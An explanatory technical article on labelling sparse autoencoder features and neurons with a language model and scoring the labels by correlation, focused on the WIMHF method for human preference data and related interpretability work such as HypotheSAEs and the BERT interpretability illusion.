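# Describing Learned Features with a Language Model and Scoring the Descriptions by Correlation

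## Learned features and why they need descriptions

Automated feature description is a method for labeling the quantities that a neural network has learned to compute. As a network is trained on a task, it learns to compute internal numbers, called features, that vary with properties of its input. One feature may be high on passages about reinforcement learning, and another on words that contain the letters "ab". Nobody chose these properties in advance, and the network doesn't come with a list of them. A feature's value on a particular input is its activation, and the feature fires on that input when its activation is not zero.

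To work out what a feature tracks, researchers used to read the texts on which it fired most strongly and look for what they had in common. Models have too many features for people to do this for all of them. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) set out to cover the 307,200 neurons (the basic units of a network) in GPT-2, a small language model by present standards. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) had 458,752 to describe in the feed-forward layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both groups used another language model to read the texts.

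A language model asked what some texts have in common will nearly always give an answer that reads well, whether or not it is right. For one neuron in Llama, Choi and colleagues printed five descriptions written by the same model, called the explainer. One was "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", which sounds reasonable but scored 0.01. Another listed word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB", and scored 0.86. Each score is the correlation between the activations predicted from the description and the real activations, measured on texts the explainer was not given. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no linear relationship.

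### Embeddings and sparse autoencoders

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to records of which chatbot responses people prefer. Its method, WIMHF, takes its features from text embeddings rather than from inside a chatbot. An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that a model computes from a passage, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. WIMHF uses OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which returns 1,536 numbers for each text.

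In general, the 1,536 numbers in an embedding don't each stand for one concept. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains that a concept is spread over many dimensions, each of which contributes to many concepts. This lets an embedding model fit many concepts into a fairly short list of numbers, but it also means the numbers can't be read one at a time.

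A sparse autoencoder is a small network that undoes some of this packing. It rewrites an embedding as a few active features out of a fixed stock, then tries to rebuild the embedding from those few alone. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, use a standard form. An encoder turns the embedding $e$ into a list of activations $z$, and a decoder turns $z$ into a reconstruction $\hat{e}$:

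$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(e - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})\big)$$

$$\hat{e} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ scores the embedding for one feature. TopK keeps the $K$ largest scores and sets the others to zero, and ReLU then sets any remaining negative scores to zero. The result, $z$, has $M$ entries, at most $K$ of them nonzero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction in embedding space, and the decoder adds up the columns of the active features, each multiplied by that feature's activation. The $b$ terms are constant offsets. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to reduce the squared distance between $e$ and $\hat{e}$.

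That objective doesn't refer to meaning, so the reason to expect readable features is indirect. The autoencoder can use only $K$ columns for each text, so it does best with columns that are useful for many texts, and people often have words for properties that recur across many texts. But some features have no good short description, and the only way to find out which is to try describing them and check.

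$M$ sets how many features the autoencoder can learn from the whole dataset, and $K$ sets how many it can use on one input. WIMHF relaxes the second limit slightly by using a variant called BatchTopK, which keeps the $B \cdot K$ largest activations across a batch of $B$ inputs, so a complicated input can have more than $K$ active features and a simple one fewer. After training, a learned threshold replaces the batch-wide ranking. $K$ is then the average number of features that fire per input.

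### Features of a pair of responses

A preference dataset records human choices between chatbot responses (or, in one of WIMHF's seven datasets, between Reddit comments). Each entry holds a prompt, two responses, and a label for the preferred one. Developers train language models on such data to make them behave more as people want, usually without a clear idea of which qualities people prefer.

We can learn people's preferences only from the ways in which a dataset's paired responses differ. For example, Movva and colleagues point out that if A and B are both secular or both traditional in every pair, no amount of labelling will show which of the two values people favour. WIMHF therefore computes an embedding for each response, $e_A$ and $e_B$, and trains its autoencoder on the difference $e_A - e_B$. The subtraction removes much of what the two responses share, such as the general subject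 of the prompt.

The prompt is not used as an input. Leaving it out makes little difference on average, even though whether a joke is welcome depends on the question. The paper tested this by predicting people's choices from embeddings with and without the prompt, measuring success by AUC, a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Responses alone gave an average AUC of 0.717. Adding the prompt raised it to 0.722, and adding terms for the interaction of prompt and response raised it to 0.726. The paper suggests this may be because responses tend to reveal the prompt, as when one opens with "For a trip to Rome under $1000". The difference was larger on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harm, where the interaction terms raised AUC from 0.647 to 0.674.

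WIMHF sets $M$ to 32 and $K$ to 4 for every dataset. Autoencoders trained on the internals of language models need room for tens of thousands of concepts because they must cover everything a text might be about, whereas two answers to one prompt differ in far fewer ways. When Movva and colleagues raised $M$ from 32 to 128, the share of features that were both well described and distinct from the others fell from 39.3% to 29.2%, and predictions of people's choices did not improve. The larger set still contained more distinct features in total, with 72 against 24 on Community Alignment, the dataset used for the running example below. Movva and colleagues describe the choice of $M$ as a judgement call. It limits what the method can find, because a difference too rare to be captured by one of the 32 features gets no description.

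### Why the features carry a sign

Swapping the two responses flips the sign of $e_A - e_B$. A feature that represents some property of responses should also change sign, with a positive activation when A has more of the property and a negative one when B has more.

ReLU makes that impossible because it sets negative numbers to zero. A zero could then mean that the property is absent or that it is more present in B. To reconstruct both kinds of pair, the autoencoder needs two features pointing in opposite directions. Movva and colleagues report that ReLU autoencoders did learn such redundant features, one for a concept in A and another for the same concept in B. They therefore replaced ReLU with the identity function, which passes every number through unchanged, so that a single feature covers both cases. The selection step also has to rank activations by magnitude, ignoring sign, for negative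 ones to be kept.

They cite support from Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), who argue in *AbsTopK* that the ban on negative activations splits two-way concepts in ordinary language-model features too. Zhu and colleagues keep the activations of largest magnitude, whatever their sign, and show a feature that is positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. Across four language models, they found better reconstruction than with the usual TopK rule. However, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) later reports worse reconstruction with AbsTopK than with TopK on a small language model and an image model, and suggests differences in training as the cause. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) built their own signed features and found, in a blind audit of each feature's two sides, that nameable opposites such as "pressure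 too high" and "pressure too low" were rare.

These doubts are much weaker against WIMHF than they might seem, because its features describe differences between two responses. When a feature describes a single text, there is no reason for its negative direction to mean the opposite of its positive one, or anything else in particular. When a feature describes a difference between responses A and B, the negative direction is the same contrast with A and B swapped, so the sign has a meaning even if the language has no pair of opposites for it.

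For example, one feature that WIMHF learned from the Community Alignment dataset has the description "emphasizes sustainability & eco-friendly options". Each set of four candidate responses in that dataset came from one language model prompted for "diverse values", so the responses differ a good deal in the values they express. In one pair, a user wants ideas for stylish clothes for a formal event. One response recommends a classic black tuxedo, and the other puts sustainability first and recommends renting or thrift shopping. The feature's activation is positive if the response that favors sustainability is response A and negative if it is response B. A larger magnitude goes with a stronger contrast between the two responses.

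A zero means that the autoencoder registered no notable difference in sustainability between the two responses. Usually this is because neither response mentions it, which is how Movva and colleagues interpret a zero. But the subtraction also gives zero when both responses emphasize sustainability equally, and the autoencoder can drop a small difference when other differences in the pair are larger. The sustainability feature is nonzero on 13% of pairs, close to the average of 12.5% (4 active features out of 32). Annotators tended to choose the response that emphasized sustainability less in these pairs, but their choices are not used to learn or describe the feature.

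### The procedure in outline

The autoencoder produces 32 columns of signed numbers, with no descriptions of the features they represent. To describe a feature, WIMHF samples five pairs from the top 5% of its activations and shows them to an explainer, GPT-5, which writes a short phrase for what distinguishes response A from response B. WIMHF repeats this with different samples to get five candidate descriptions. For each candidate, a second language model, the judge (GPT-5-mini), labels 300 held-out pairs on which the feature fires, without seeing the activations. The label is +1 if the description fits A more, −1 if it fits B more, and 0 if it applies to neither. The Pearson correlation between these labels and the signed activations is the description's fidelity. WIMHF keeps the candidate with the highest fidelity, but drops the feature if that correlation is not statistically significant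 after a correction for the number of features tested.

Describing and scoring features also helps check the step that learned them. Movva and colleagues applied both steps to two simpler sets of 32 features: the embedding dimensions that vary most, and the top principal components, which are the directions of greatest variance in the data. Averaged over seven datasets, the autoencoder's features did clearly better.

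| Source of the 32 features | Mean fidelity | Features with a significant description |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.33 | 19.6 |
| Highest-variance embedding dimensions | 0.20 | 12.7 |
| Principal components | 0.13 | 4.9 |

So the autoencoder earns its place, and the raw dimensions are less hopeless than the theory of packed concepts would suggest. Even with the autoencoder, more than a third of the features end up without a usable description. Of the 19.6 that have one, 18.0 are also distinct from each other. (That is 56% of 32, well above the 39.3% from the test of different values of $M$, so the two counts presumably apply different standards of redundancy.)

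### Where the method came from

Most parts of the procedure predate WIMHF. In May 2023 Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write and score explanations for every neuron in GPT-2, with scores based on individual tokens (words or fragments of words). OpenAI reported that the vast majority scored poorly, though more than 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8. In August 2024 O'Neill and colleagues described autoencoder features instead of neurons, using autoencoders trained on text embeddings of about 425,000 scientific abstracts. They had one model label each feature and a second model give a confidence that the feature would fire on a new abstract, then correlated that confidence with whether the feature fired.

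Two months later Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, released descriptions for all the Llama neurons counted above. They sampled 25 candidates each time and kept the one whose predictions correlated best with activations on held-out text. Llama's neurons can take positive or negative values, and Transluce described the two sides separately. HypotheSAEs, the 2025 method of Movva, Peng and colleagues, applied the autoencoder on embeddings to practical questions about single texts, such as which headlines attract clicks. It scored descriptions by F1, a measure for yes-or-no labels that combines the share of predicted "yes" labels that are correct with the share of true "yes" labels that are found. Movva and colleagues released WIMHF in October 2025 and published it at the ICLR conference in 2026. WIMHF went back to correlation because it used pairs of responses, and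 the judge had to say which response a description fitted as well as give a yes or no.

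## Choosing the examples the language model sees

A feature can fire on thousands of inputs, but the language model that describes it sees only a few of them. WIMHF uses five pairs, and HypotheSAEs uses 20 texts. The model can only describe what those examples contain, so the choice of examples determines much of the description.

When Movva and colleagues tested HypotheSAEs on Yelp restaurant reviews, they had the explainer describe each of 20 features ten times, with a new random sample of reviews each time. The median F1 was 0.79 for a feature's best description and 0.53 for its worst. One feature's best description was "mentions disputes or issues related to billing or refunds", while its worst was a vaguer one about restaurants trying to deal with complaints. The samples may not account for all of the difference, because the explainer's output was also partly random and the experiment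 doesn't separate the two effects.

### Examples from the top of the range

The obvious choice is the inputs with the highest activations. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), reports that OpenAI's 2023 project ran 50,000 texts through its model, used the top 20 for each neuron, and found that these worked better than random texts. Neurons are inactive on most text, so a random sample gives the explainer little evidence of what activates them.

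The drawback is that the top 20 of 50,000 examples show only a neuron's strongest responses, and it may respond to other things at moderate strength. OpenAI accordingly wrote that a score of 0.8 meant a description accounted for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior".

WIMHF uses less extreme examples. It draws five pairs at random from the top 5%, with a new random seed for each of the five candidate descriptions. It ignores the negative end of the range, but this should lose little because WIMHF puts the two responses in each pair in random order beforehand, so both ends should show the same contrasts.

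HypotheSAEs draws its ten strong examples from the top tenth of a feature's activations above zero. This worked well on the larger datasets, but on a set of about 12,000 Wikipedia articles, Movva and colleagues found the descriptions too specific. The explainer would write "articles about Napoleon" for a feature that fired on European leaders in general. The small size of the dataset probably explains this. About 8,000 articles remained after some were set aside for testing, and in the smallest autoencoder a typical feature could fire on about an eighth of them, or 1,000. The top tenth is then only about 100 articles, which can easily over-represent one subject.

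They fixed it by sampling from a wider range, using the top fifth for Wikipedia articles and news headlines and the top half for congressional bills. The right level of detail depends on what the user needs, and for Wikipedia they chose the range that made descriptions about as detailed as the dataset's existing topic labels. That is reasonable, but someone exploring a dataset without topic labels must choose the range by their own judgment.

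### Examples from across the range

The alternative is to include weak activations on purpose. In quantile sampling, a researcher sorts the inputs that activate a feature by activation strength, divides the list into equal parts, such as deciles, and takes examples from each.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues compared this with two other methods in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025, first released in 2024), using autoencoder features from the language model Gemma 2 9B. They showed the explainer 40 short excerpts per feature and tested each description on 100 texts that fired the feature, ten from each decile, and 100 that didn't. The table gives the median of three scores. In detection, a judge uses the description to decide which texts fire the feature. In fuzzing, the judge decides whether the feature fires on the words marked in a text. The embedding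 score measures how well the similarity between the embeddings of the description and the text separates texts that fire the feature from those that don't. Guessing would score about 0.5 on all three.

| Examples shown to the explainer | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top activations only | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Random texts that fire the feature | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each quantile | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
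| None (a random description) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Sampling more widely gives slightly better results on two measures and slightly worse results on the third. These differences are small compared with the variation between features. With top examples, the middle half of features had detection scores from 0.62 to 0.82.

The medians also don't show that descriptions written from top examples were better at ruling out texts that didn't activate the feature but worse at recognizing texts that activated it weakly. All the descriptions did worse as activations weakened, but those written from top examples got worse faster. Paulo and colleagues point out that a test using only the strongest texts would have missed this. A researcher who both writes and tests descriptions using only the strongest examples will therefore overestimate their quality. WIMHF avoids this mistake by testing on pairs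 that activate the feature at any strength.

Two of their features show opposite extremes of this trade-off. The explainer described the first as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects, when it was given top examples. When it was given randomly chosen texts on which the feature fired, it added "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. This suggests that the feature depends on spelling as well as on the notion of protection. Random texts gave a worse description of the second feature. The description from top examples was about food, leftovers and eating and scored 0.89 on detection, while the one from random texts was about words that occur near prepositions and articles and scored 0.54, hardly better than guessing.

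Neither method is reliable for every feature. Top examples make the pattern easy to see but may show only part of it. Weak examples show more of what the feature responds to, but each is mostly about other things, and with enough of them the explainer can miss the pattern altogether.

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall et al., 2026) describes sampling from across the activation distribution as the typical approach. The paper's own pipeline sorts documents into quantile bins by each document's highest activation, and adds a bin of documents on which the feature doesn't fire. It samples ten documents across the bins and cuts each to a short snippet around the word with the highest activation. It marks every word whose activation is more than 10% of the feature's maximum, and shows the explainer the snippets grouped by bin.

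The grouping lets the explainer see which snippets activate the feature only weakly. That may help, but it doesn't fully solve the problem, because Paulo and colleagues also showed activation strengths by default and still got the useless description of the food feature. Dividing only ten documents among the bins also leaves very few for each part of the range. WIMHF, published the same year, still samples only from the top of the range.

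More examples help up to a point. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, the median detection score was 0.71 with 10 excerpts, 0.74 with 40 and 0.73 with 60. Movva and colleagues found that cutting the HypotheSAEs sample from 20 texts to 10 lowered F1 by 0.03, and that raising it to 50 made no difference. WIMHF's five pairs contain only ten responses, which looks low by these standards, though each pair provides information that two unrelated texts don't.

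### What contrast examples add

If ten English restaurant reviews strongly activate the same feature, most of them probably also mention food. These examples alone don't show whether the language, the topic or the mention of food matters. The explainer can rule out some of these properties if it also sees contrast examples, which activate the feature weakly or not at all. For example, if the contrast reviews also mention food, then food isn't what activates the feature.

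Examples where the feature doesn't fire rule out more descriptions when they resemble the examples where it fires strongly. Random texts usually differ from the strong examples in almost every way, so almost any description of the strong examples will separate the two groups. Paulo and colleagues raise this problem for the examples used to test a description, but it also applies to those shown to the model that writes it. Suppose a feature fires on a certain word, but only in legal documents. Random texts are unlikely to contain the word at all, so they can't show that the legal setting matters. Paulo and colleagues suggest using similar features to find counterexamples, where similar features are those with nearby directions in the autoencoder's decoder.

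HypotheSAEs gets closer contrasts in a different way. It takes its ten contrast texts from the bottom tenth of the activations above zero, where the feature fires only weakly. The explainer then has to find a concept that is present in the strong texts and absent from the weak ones. However, the weak texts may also contain the concept. If a review that mentions a refund in passing weakly activates the refund feature, counting it as a negative example pushes the description from "mentions a refund" towards "is mainly about a refund".

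Movva and colleagues compared this scheme with the older one, which contrasts top texts with random texts, on 100 features from the Yelp reviews. F1 did not differ significantly. The older scheme gave more specific descriptions, with higher precision (the feature usually fired where the description applied) and lower recall (the description missed more of the texts on which the feature fired). The researchers attributed this to the top texts, which tend to share something narrower than texts drawn at random from the top tenth.

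This is weak evidence about contrast examples in particular, because the two schemes differ in their strong examples too. The test also favoured HypotheSAEs' own scheme, because it computed F1 on texts from the top and bottom tenths, the groups that scheme shows to the explainer. The scheme still did not score higher, which suggests that the choice affects the score less than it affects how specific the descriptions are. Movva and colleagues preferred the scheme because its descriptions were more specific, although their released code uses top against random examples by default, for simplicity.

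A preference dataset makes most of this unnecessary. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so each example comes with a contrasting one on the same topic and in the same language. Besides the pair about formal clothes, Movva and colleagues print two more for the sustainability feature. In one, about building a website, a response recommends a web host that runs on renewable energy. In the other, about the growth of remote work, a response mentions lower emissions from commuting. The other response in each pair covers the same subject without mentioning the environment. Topic can't explain the difference within a pair, and sustainability is almost the only difference that all three pairs share.

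Sharing a prompt doesn't separate differences that tend to occur together. The response that recommends renting clothes also tells the user what ought to matter to them, while the tuxedo response doesn't. If responses that promote sustainability are usually also a bit preachy, five pairs won't show whether the feature tracks sustainability or preachiness.

### When the sample shares an accident

Holding the topic fixed within each pair also doesn't guarantee that topics vary between pairs. Another feature that WIMHF found in Community Alignment has the description "recommends off-the-beaten-path options". The five pairs drawn for it could all happen to come from travel questions, with response A suggesting a quiet neighborhood or a little-known village each time and response B listing the famous sights.

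The explainer won't write "is about travel", because that is also true of the B responses. But it could easily write "recommends lesser-known travel destinations", which fits all five A responses and none of the B responses. Since every response in the sample is about travel, the explainer has no evidence that it should leave out the word "travel". The shared prompt keeps the explainer from giving the topic as the description, but the description can still be limited to that topic.

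The mistake shows up on held-out pairs. Suppose a user asks for films to watch, and response A lists obscure films while response B lists blockbusters. The feature's activation is positive, but a judge given the travel description has to answer 0 because neither response recommends a destination.

A simplified case shows how much this costs. Let every activation in the test be +1 or −1, in equal numbers, and let the judge make no errors. The broad description then has a correlation of 1 with the activations. If a share $p$ of the test pairs are about travel, the narrow description gets those pairs right and gives 0 for the rest. Its covariance with the activations is $p$, the variance of its labels is also $p$, and the variance of the activations is 1. Its correlation is therefore

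$$r = \frac{p}{\sqrt{1 \cdot p}} = \sqrt{p}$$

The narrow description scores 0.71 if half of the pairs are about travel and 0.45 if a fifth are. A description that misses half the cases therefore loses less than a third of the score. A broad candidate would score higher, but if there isn't one, the narrow description could be kept as the feature's meaning.

Sampling with five seeds reduces the risk that every candidate description is too narrow. If 40% of the pairs in the top 5% are about travel, a sample of five will be all travel about 1% of the time ($0.4^5$), and the chance that all five samples will be all travel is negligible. At least one candidate should therefore come from a sample with mixed topics, so the language model may write the broad description, which can then score highest.

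But if 90% of the top pairs are about travel, each sample has a 59% chance of containing only travel pairs, and there is about a 7% chance that all five samples will. Even a mixed sample will usually have only one pair about something else. The top pairs could well be this skewed, since responses about travel can differ sharply in how unconventional they are. Drawing again reduces the risk of an unrepresentative sample, but it doesn't help if the top 5% is itself lopsided. In that case, the solution is to sample from a wider range, as HypotheSAEs did to avoid "Napoleon", or to read more of the data. Movva and colleagues call their descriptions "only a starting point" and advise users to look at examples with a range of feature values.

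### The interpretability illusion

The dataset as a whole can mislead in the same way. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in the final layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. Among questions from Quora, those that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they were about events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, they were about characters taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each list had a clear pattern, so a researcher with only one dataset would have had no reason to doubt it.

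Neuron 221 was not unusual. Annotators read sets of ten sentences from four datasets without knowing whether the sentences were the ones that most activated a neuron or were chosen at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top-activating sentences, compared with 14% of the random sets. Across the four datasets, each neuron showed 2.5 different patterns on average.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also tried random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons that nobody would expect to represent anything. Annotators found patterns in 82% of the sets of top examples for these directions, as often as for neurons. A clear pattern in a unit's top examples is therefore poor evidence that the unit represents that pattern, even when the examples do share it.

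They offer three causes. First, sentences from each dataset fall in their own region of BERT's embedding space, so the sentences furthest along a given direction differ in kind between datasets. Second, neighboring sentences within a region resemble each other, so those at the far edge often have something in common, whatever the direction. Third, people differ in how readily they see patterns. One annotator reported an average of 0.56 patterns per set, and another reported 1.6.

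Examples at the edges are also unlikely to be typical. On the Quora data, the 1% of sentences furthest from the others supplied 48% of all top activations, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 neurons. Removing these outliers did not eliminate the illusion.

Some of the meaning carried over between datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This held for 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs within a single dataset, but for only 1.9% across all four, which is still far more than chance would produce.

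Sparse autoencoder features should be less prone to this illusion than BERT's neurons. A neuron has some value on every sentence, so every dataset has ten sentences that activate it most, whether or not they are meaningful. An autoencoder feature is zero on most inputs, and if it never fires on novels, novels provide no misleading examples. But the illusion arose as readily for random directions as for neurons, so choosing a better direction doesn't rule it out.

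A simple check is to count how many datasets the top examples come from. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) does this for neurons that promote a particular next word, using text from the Pile, a corpus assembled from many smaller datasets. Each neuron's top examples came from at least two of those datasets, which makes a consistent pattern more convincing. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur for a neuron that reaches its maximum in only one kind of text.

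The corpus also determines which features fire often enough to describe. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through an autoencoder with 131,000 features per layer. On average, 15% of the features never fired, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. With the Pile, which was closer to the autoencoder's training data, the figures fell to 1% and 15%. Among the features that fired often enough to describe, median detection scores were similar, at 0.74 on the web text and 0.76 on the Pile. The two corpora could still have led to different descriptions. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' study, the patterns looked equally good on each dataset but differed between datasets.

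WIMHF trains a separate autoencoder on each of seven preference datasets, and draws both the explainer's pairs and the test pairs from that dataset. As a result, the features differ considerably between datasets. For example, PRISM and Community Alignment both instructed annotators to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models, and its features are mostly about whether a response engages with the question or declines to. Community Alignment used a single model, and its features are about content, such as environmental issues or social justice.

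Held-out pairs from the same dataset can't reveal the illusion, because a pattern peculiar to that dataset will hold in them too. This does little harm when a description is used only to explain the dataset it came from, which is WIMHF's main purpose. Before applying the description more widely, a researcher would have to run the same autoencoder on pairs from a second dataset and check whether the description still matches the activations there.

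## Asking for the concept that distinguishes the examples

WIMHF draws five pairs for a feature and puts them into a prompt for GPT-5, set to low reasoning effort. The prompt tells GPT-5 that it is a machine learning researcher who wants to know which text feature makes a neuron fire. Each example consists of a context (usually the user's message), a response A and a response B. Movva and colleagues leave out the activations, so the prompt doesn't indicate which pair shows the feature most strongly.

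Other results suggest that leaving out the activation values does no harm. When Movva and colleagues tested HypotheSAEs, F1 fell by 0.06 with a sorted list of texts and their activations instead of separate lists of strong and weak examples. Choi and colleagues also got lower scores when they printed an activation beside every token than when they only marked the strongest tokens.

GPT-5 is given the user's message, while the autoencoder received only the two responses. The responses would be hard to follow without the message, but including it lets GPT-5 describe a feature by something the autoencoder can't have detected. For example, one description from LMArena, a dataset of people's votes between chatbots, is "doesn't follow single-word ('Yes'/'No') answer instruction". Without the instruction, the autoencoder could at most have detected a longer answer next to a bare yes or no.

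### The rules and what they cost

GPT-5 has to identify the most apparent difference between A and B in each pair, then look for one feature that is consistent with all five pairs. For the sustainability feature, the most apparent difference might be renting clothes in one pair and a web host that runs on renewable energy in another. Neither fits the other pair, so GPT-5 has to find a broader concept that fits both. But the most apparent difference may not be the one the feature tracks. If the feature tracks preachiness, for example, GPT-5 will probably still write "sustainability".

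The prompt also includes the claim that A and B differ along a single axis in every pair. This claim discourages GPT-5 from listing every difference, but it is false. A pair has four active features on average, so the autoencoder usually represents several differences between A and B.

The statement causes more trouble when the feature is a mixture. GPT-5 must give exactly one description and can't answer that the pairs have nothing in common, so it will write a description even for a mixed feature. One description that WIMHF kept for Community Alignment, "omits social justice, environmental, and AI/data themes", seems to combine three subjects.

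The description has to be concrete, and Movva and colleagues give "is helpful" as an example of what to avoid. Nearly any good response is helpful, and a judge would have trouble applying the phrase consistently. But a feature could track a general quality such as polish, and the explainer would then have to name one symptom of it instead of the quality itself. The description should also be short, which makes it easy to read and apply but leaves no room for exceptions or differences of degree.

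GPT-5 must not mention "response A" or "response B" or use comparatives such as "more". The description has to apply to a single response, because a phrase like "more detailed than response B" is meaningless without the pair. This is awkward for features that are differences of degree, such as length. On LMArena, a length feature is described as "gives terse responses", although a 200-word response is terse compared with one of 600 words and long compared with one of 20. The judge restores the comparison by deciding which of two responses fits the description better.

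Three sample descriptions show GPT-5 the expected style. One of them, "fulfills a harmful request instead of refusing", reappears word for word as the description of a feature from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The description may well be right, since the dataset is about harmful requests and the description passed the test, but the repetition suggests that samples can influence the wording. Choi and colleagues found that one worked example in the prompt gave better scores than several, possibly because the descriptions were more varied with only one.

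HypotheSAEs, unlike WIMHF, also requires a description to be as specific as possible while still fitting every strong example. If the examples mention golden and Labrador retrievers, "mentions retriever dogs" is right and "mentions dogs" is too broad. The rule prevents vague answers, but it worsens the effect of an unlucky sample. If every strong example happens to be about travel, the rule limits the description to travel. WIMHF needs the rule less because response B already rules out descriptions broad enough to fit both responses.

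Neither prompt includes the descriptions of other features, so the explainer can't check that a new description is distinct from them. For PRISM, WIMHF kept three separate features described as "doesn't mention being an AI/language model", "doesn't self-identify as a conversational assistant" and "avoids the phrase 'As an AI'". These features may respond to different things, but a reader can't tell from the descriptions. *DECODE* (2026), a study of why automated descriptions fail, gives a similar example of two features that fire on arbitrary subsets of mathematical terms.

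### Negated descriptions

The three PRISM descriptions are all phrased as negations because GPT-5 has to describe each feature by what is true of response A. The pairs come from the top of the feature's range, where A is the response at the positive end of the contrast, and sometimes that end is defined by the absence of something. If every B response discusses the environment and no A response does, the prompt requires the description "does not discuss the environment".

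Without this rule, the explainer would tend to name whatever stands out, which here is the environment. The judge would then label most held-out pairs the wrong way round, and the description would get a negative correlation even though GPT-5 had identified the right subject.

Features like this are common because training doesn't fix a feature's sign. If a feature's activations and its decoder column both changed sign, the reconstruction would be the same. So it is largely chance whether a feature comes out as "discusses food" or "doesn't discuss food". Of the 31 descriptions that WIMHF kept for Community Alignment, eight begin with "doesn't", "avoids" or "omits".

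Negated descriptions take some effort to read. Annotators favored responses that fit "doesn't emphasize community or social ties", so emphasizing community or social ties counted against a response. Movva and colleagues could have reversed the sign of the activations and removed the "doesn't" without losing anything, since the order of the responses in each pair is random.

A negation also doesn't describe what response A contains. "Doesn't discuss food" is true of nearly every response and is informative only because the other response does discuss food. Many of the descriptions avoid this problem by naming both sides of the contrast, as in "provides direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions". But that sets two conditions, so the judge has to decide how to treat a response that gives direct advice and then asks a clarifying question.

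### Several candidates for each feature

An unrepresentative sample or a poor choice of words can spoil a description, so WIMHF has GPT-5 write five candidates for each feature, compared with three in HypotheSAEs. The choice between candidates can matter a lot. In the Yelp experiment with ten descriptions per feature, Movva and colleagues predicted star ratings using the descriptions with the best F1, then using those with the worst. The best set explained 76% of the variance in ratings and the worst set 61%. For the refund feature, the best description explained 10% by itself and the worst 0.3%.

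A single description will usually fall between these extremes. On average, the best of three candidates scored 0.04 higher in F1 than a single candidate, and the best of five scored only 0.01 higher still. Picking the highest of several noisy scores also slightly inflates the winner's score. Choi and colleagues also found diminishing returns with up to 50 candidates. The best candidate's average score followed a power law closely enough that a curve fitted to the first 25 predicted the rest.

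Scoring accounts for most of the cost. For 20 features from congressional speeches, HypotheSAEs cost $1.29 at January 2025 prices and took 18 minutes, including training the autoencoder. With one candidate description per feature and no scoring, it cost $0.15 and took 8 minutes. When scoring, the judge checks 200 texts for each of 60 candidates, and these 12,000 judgments used about 7.2 million tokens, while the explainer used about 0.2 million.

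The cheap version did nearly as well. Of its 20 descriptions, 14 were significant predictors of the speaker's party, compared with 15 for the full version, and both sets had an AUC of 0.70. But HypotheSAEs later checks whether each description predicts the outcome, so a bad one can still be rejected. WIMHF relies on the score to decide which features have a usable description. It could save money by writing and scoring only one candidate, which would reduce the judge's work from 48,000 pairs per dataset to 9,600.

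In *HypotheSAEs*, the guide to their released code, Movva, Peng and colleagues now default to one candidate description and suggest three when descriptions don't match the activations. In their example with 20,000 Yelp reviews, writing the descriptions with GPT-5.2 costs $0.15 and scoring them with GPT-5-mini costs $0.19, so there is little reason to skip the scoring.

Choosing among candidates works only if they differ, which may be why step-by-step reasoning did not help in either project. In HypotheSAEs, it lowered F1 by 0.03, which was not significant, and sometimes produced no description. It also lowered scores in Choi and colleagues' tests, and they suspected that the descriptions had become less varied. These tests used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Movva and colleagues thought that models built for reasoning might do better, and WIMHF uses such a model, GPT-5.

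### Revising a description against counterexamples

The explainer writes each new candidate description from scratch. It could instead correct an existing description using the examples that description gets wrong. For example, if it wrote "recommends lesser-known travel destinations" but the feature also fired on a pair about films, it could widen the description to "recommends off-the-beaten-path options". Another random sample of travel pairs would not have shown that the description was too narrow.

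OpenAI tried this in its 2023 project. GPT-4 thought up possible counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing how the neuron responded to them, and scores went up. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, describe a later system, SAGE, in which an agent repeatedly proposes, tests and refines a description. (Some agents also change a feature and observe the effect on the model's output, which is a different kind of evidence.)

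Choi and colleagues provide a rough comparison of revising descriptions with sampling many of them, though their reviser was a person. For 100 neurons, an expert read the same kind of excerpts as the explainer, and could score a description and then improve it. The expert wrote three descriptions per neuron on average and spent 3.6 minutes on each neuron. On new text, the expert's best descriptions scored 0.55 on average, while the best of 25 from the automated explainer scored 0.61 and scored higher than the expert's on 75 of the 100 neurons.

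So 25 attempts without feedback did better than three attempts with it. This shows that an easy way of producing many candidates is hard to beat. Because the number of attempts and the writer both differed, we can't conclude that revision is a poor use of an attempt.

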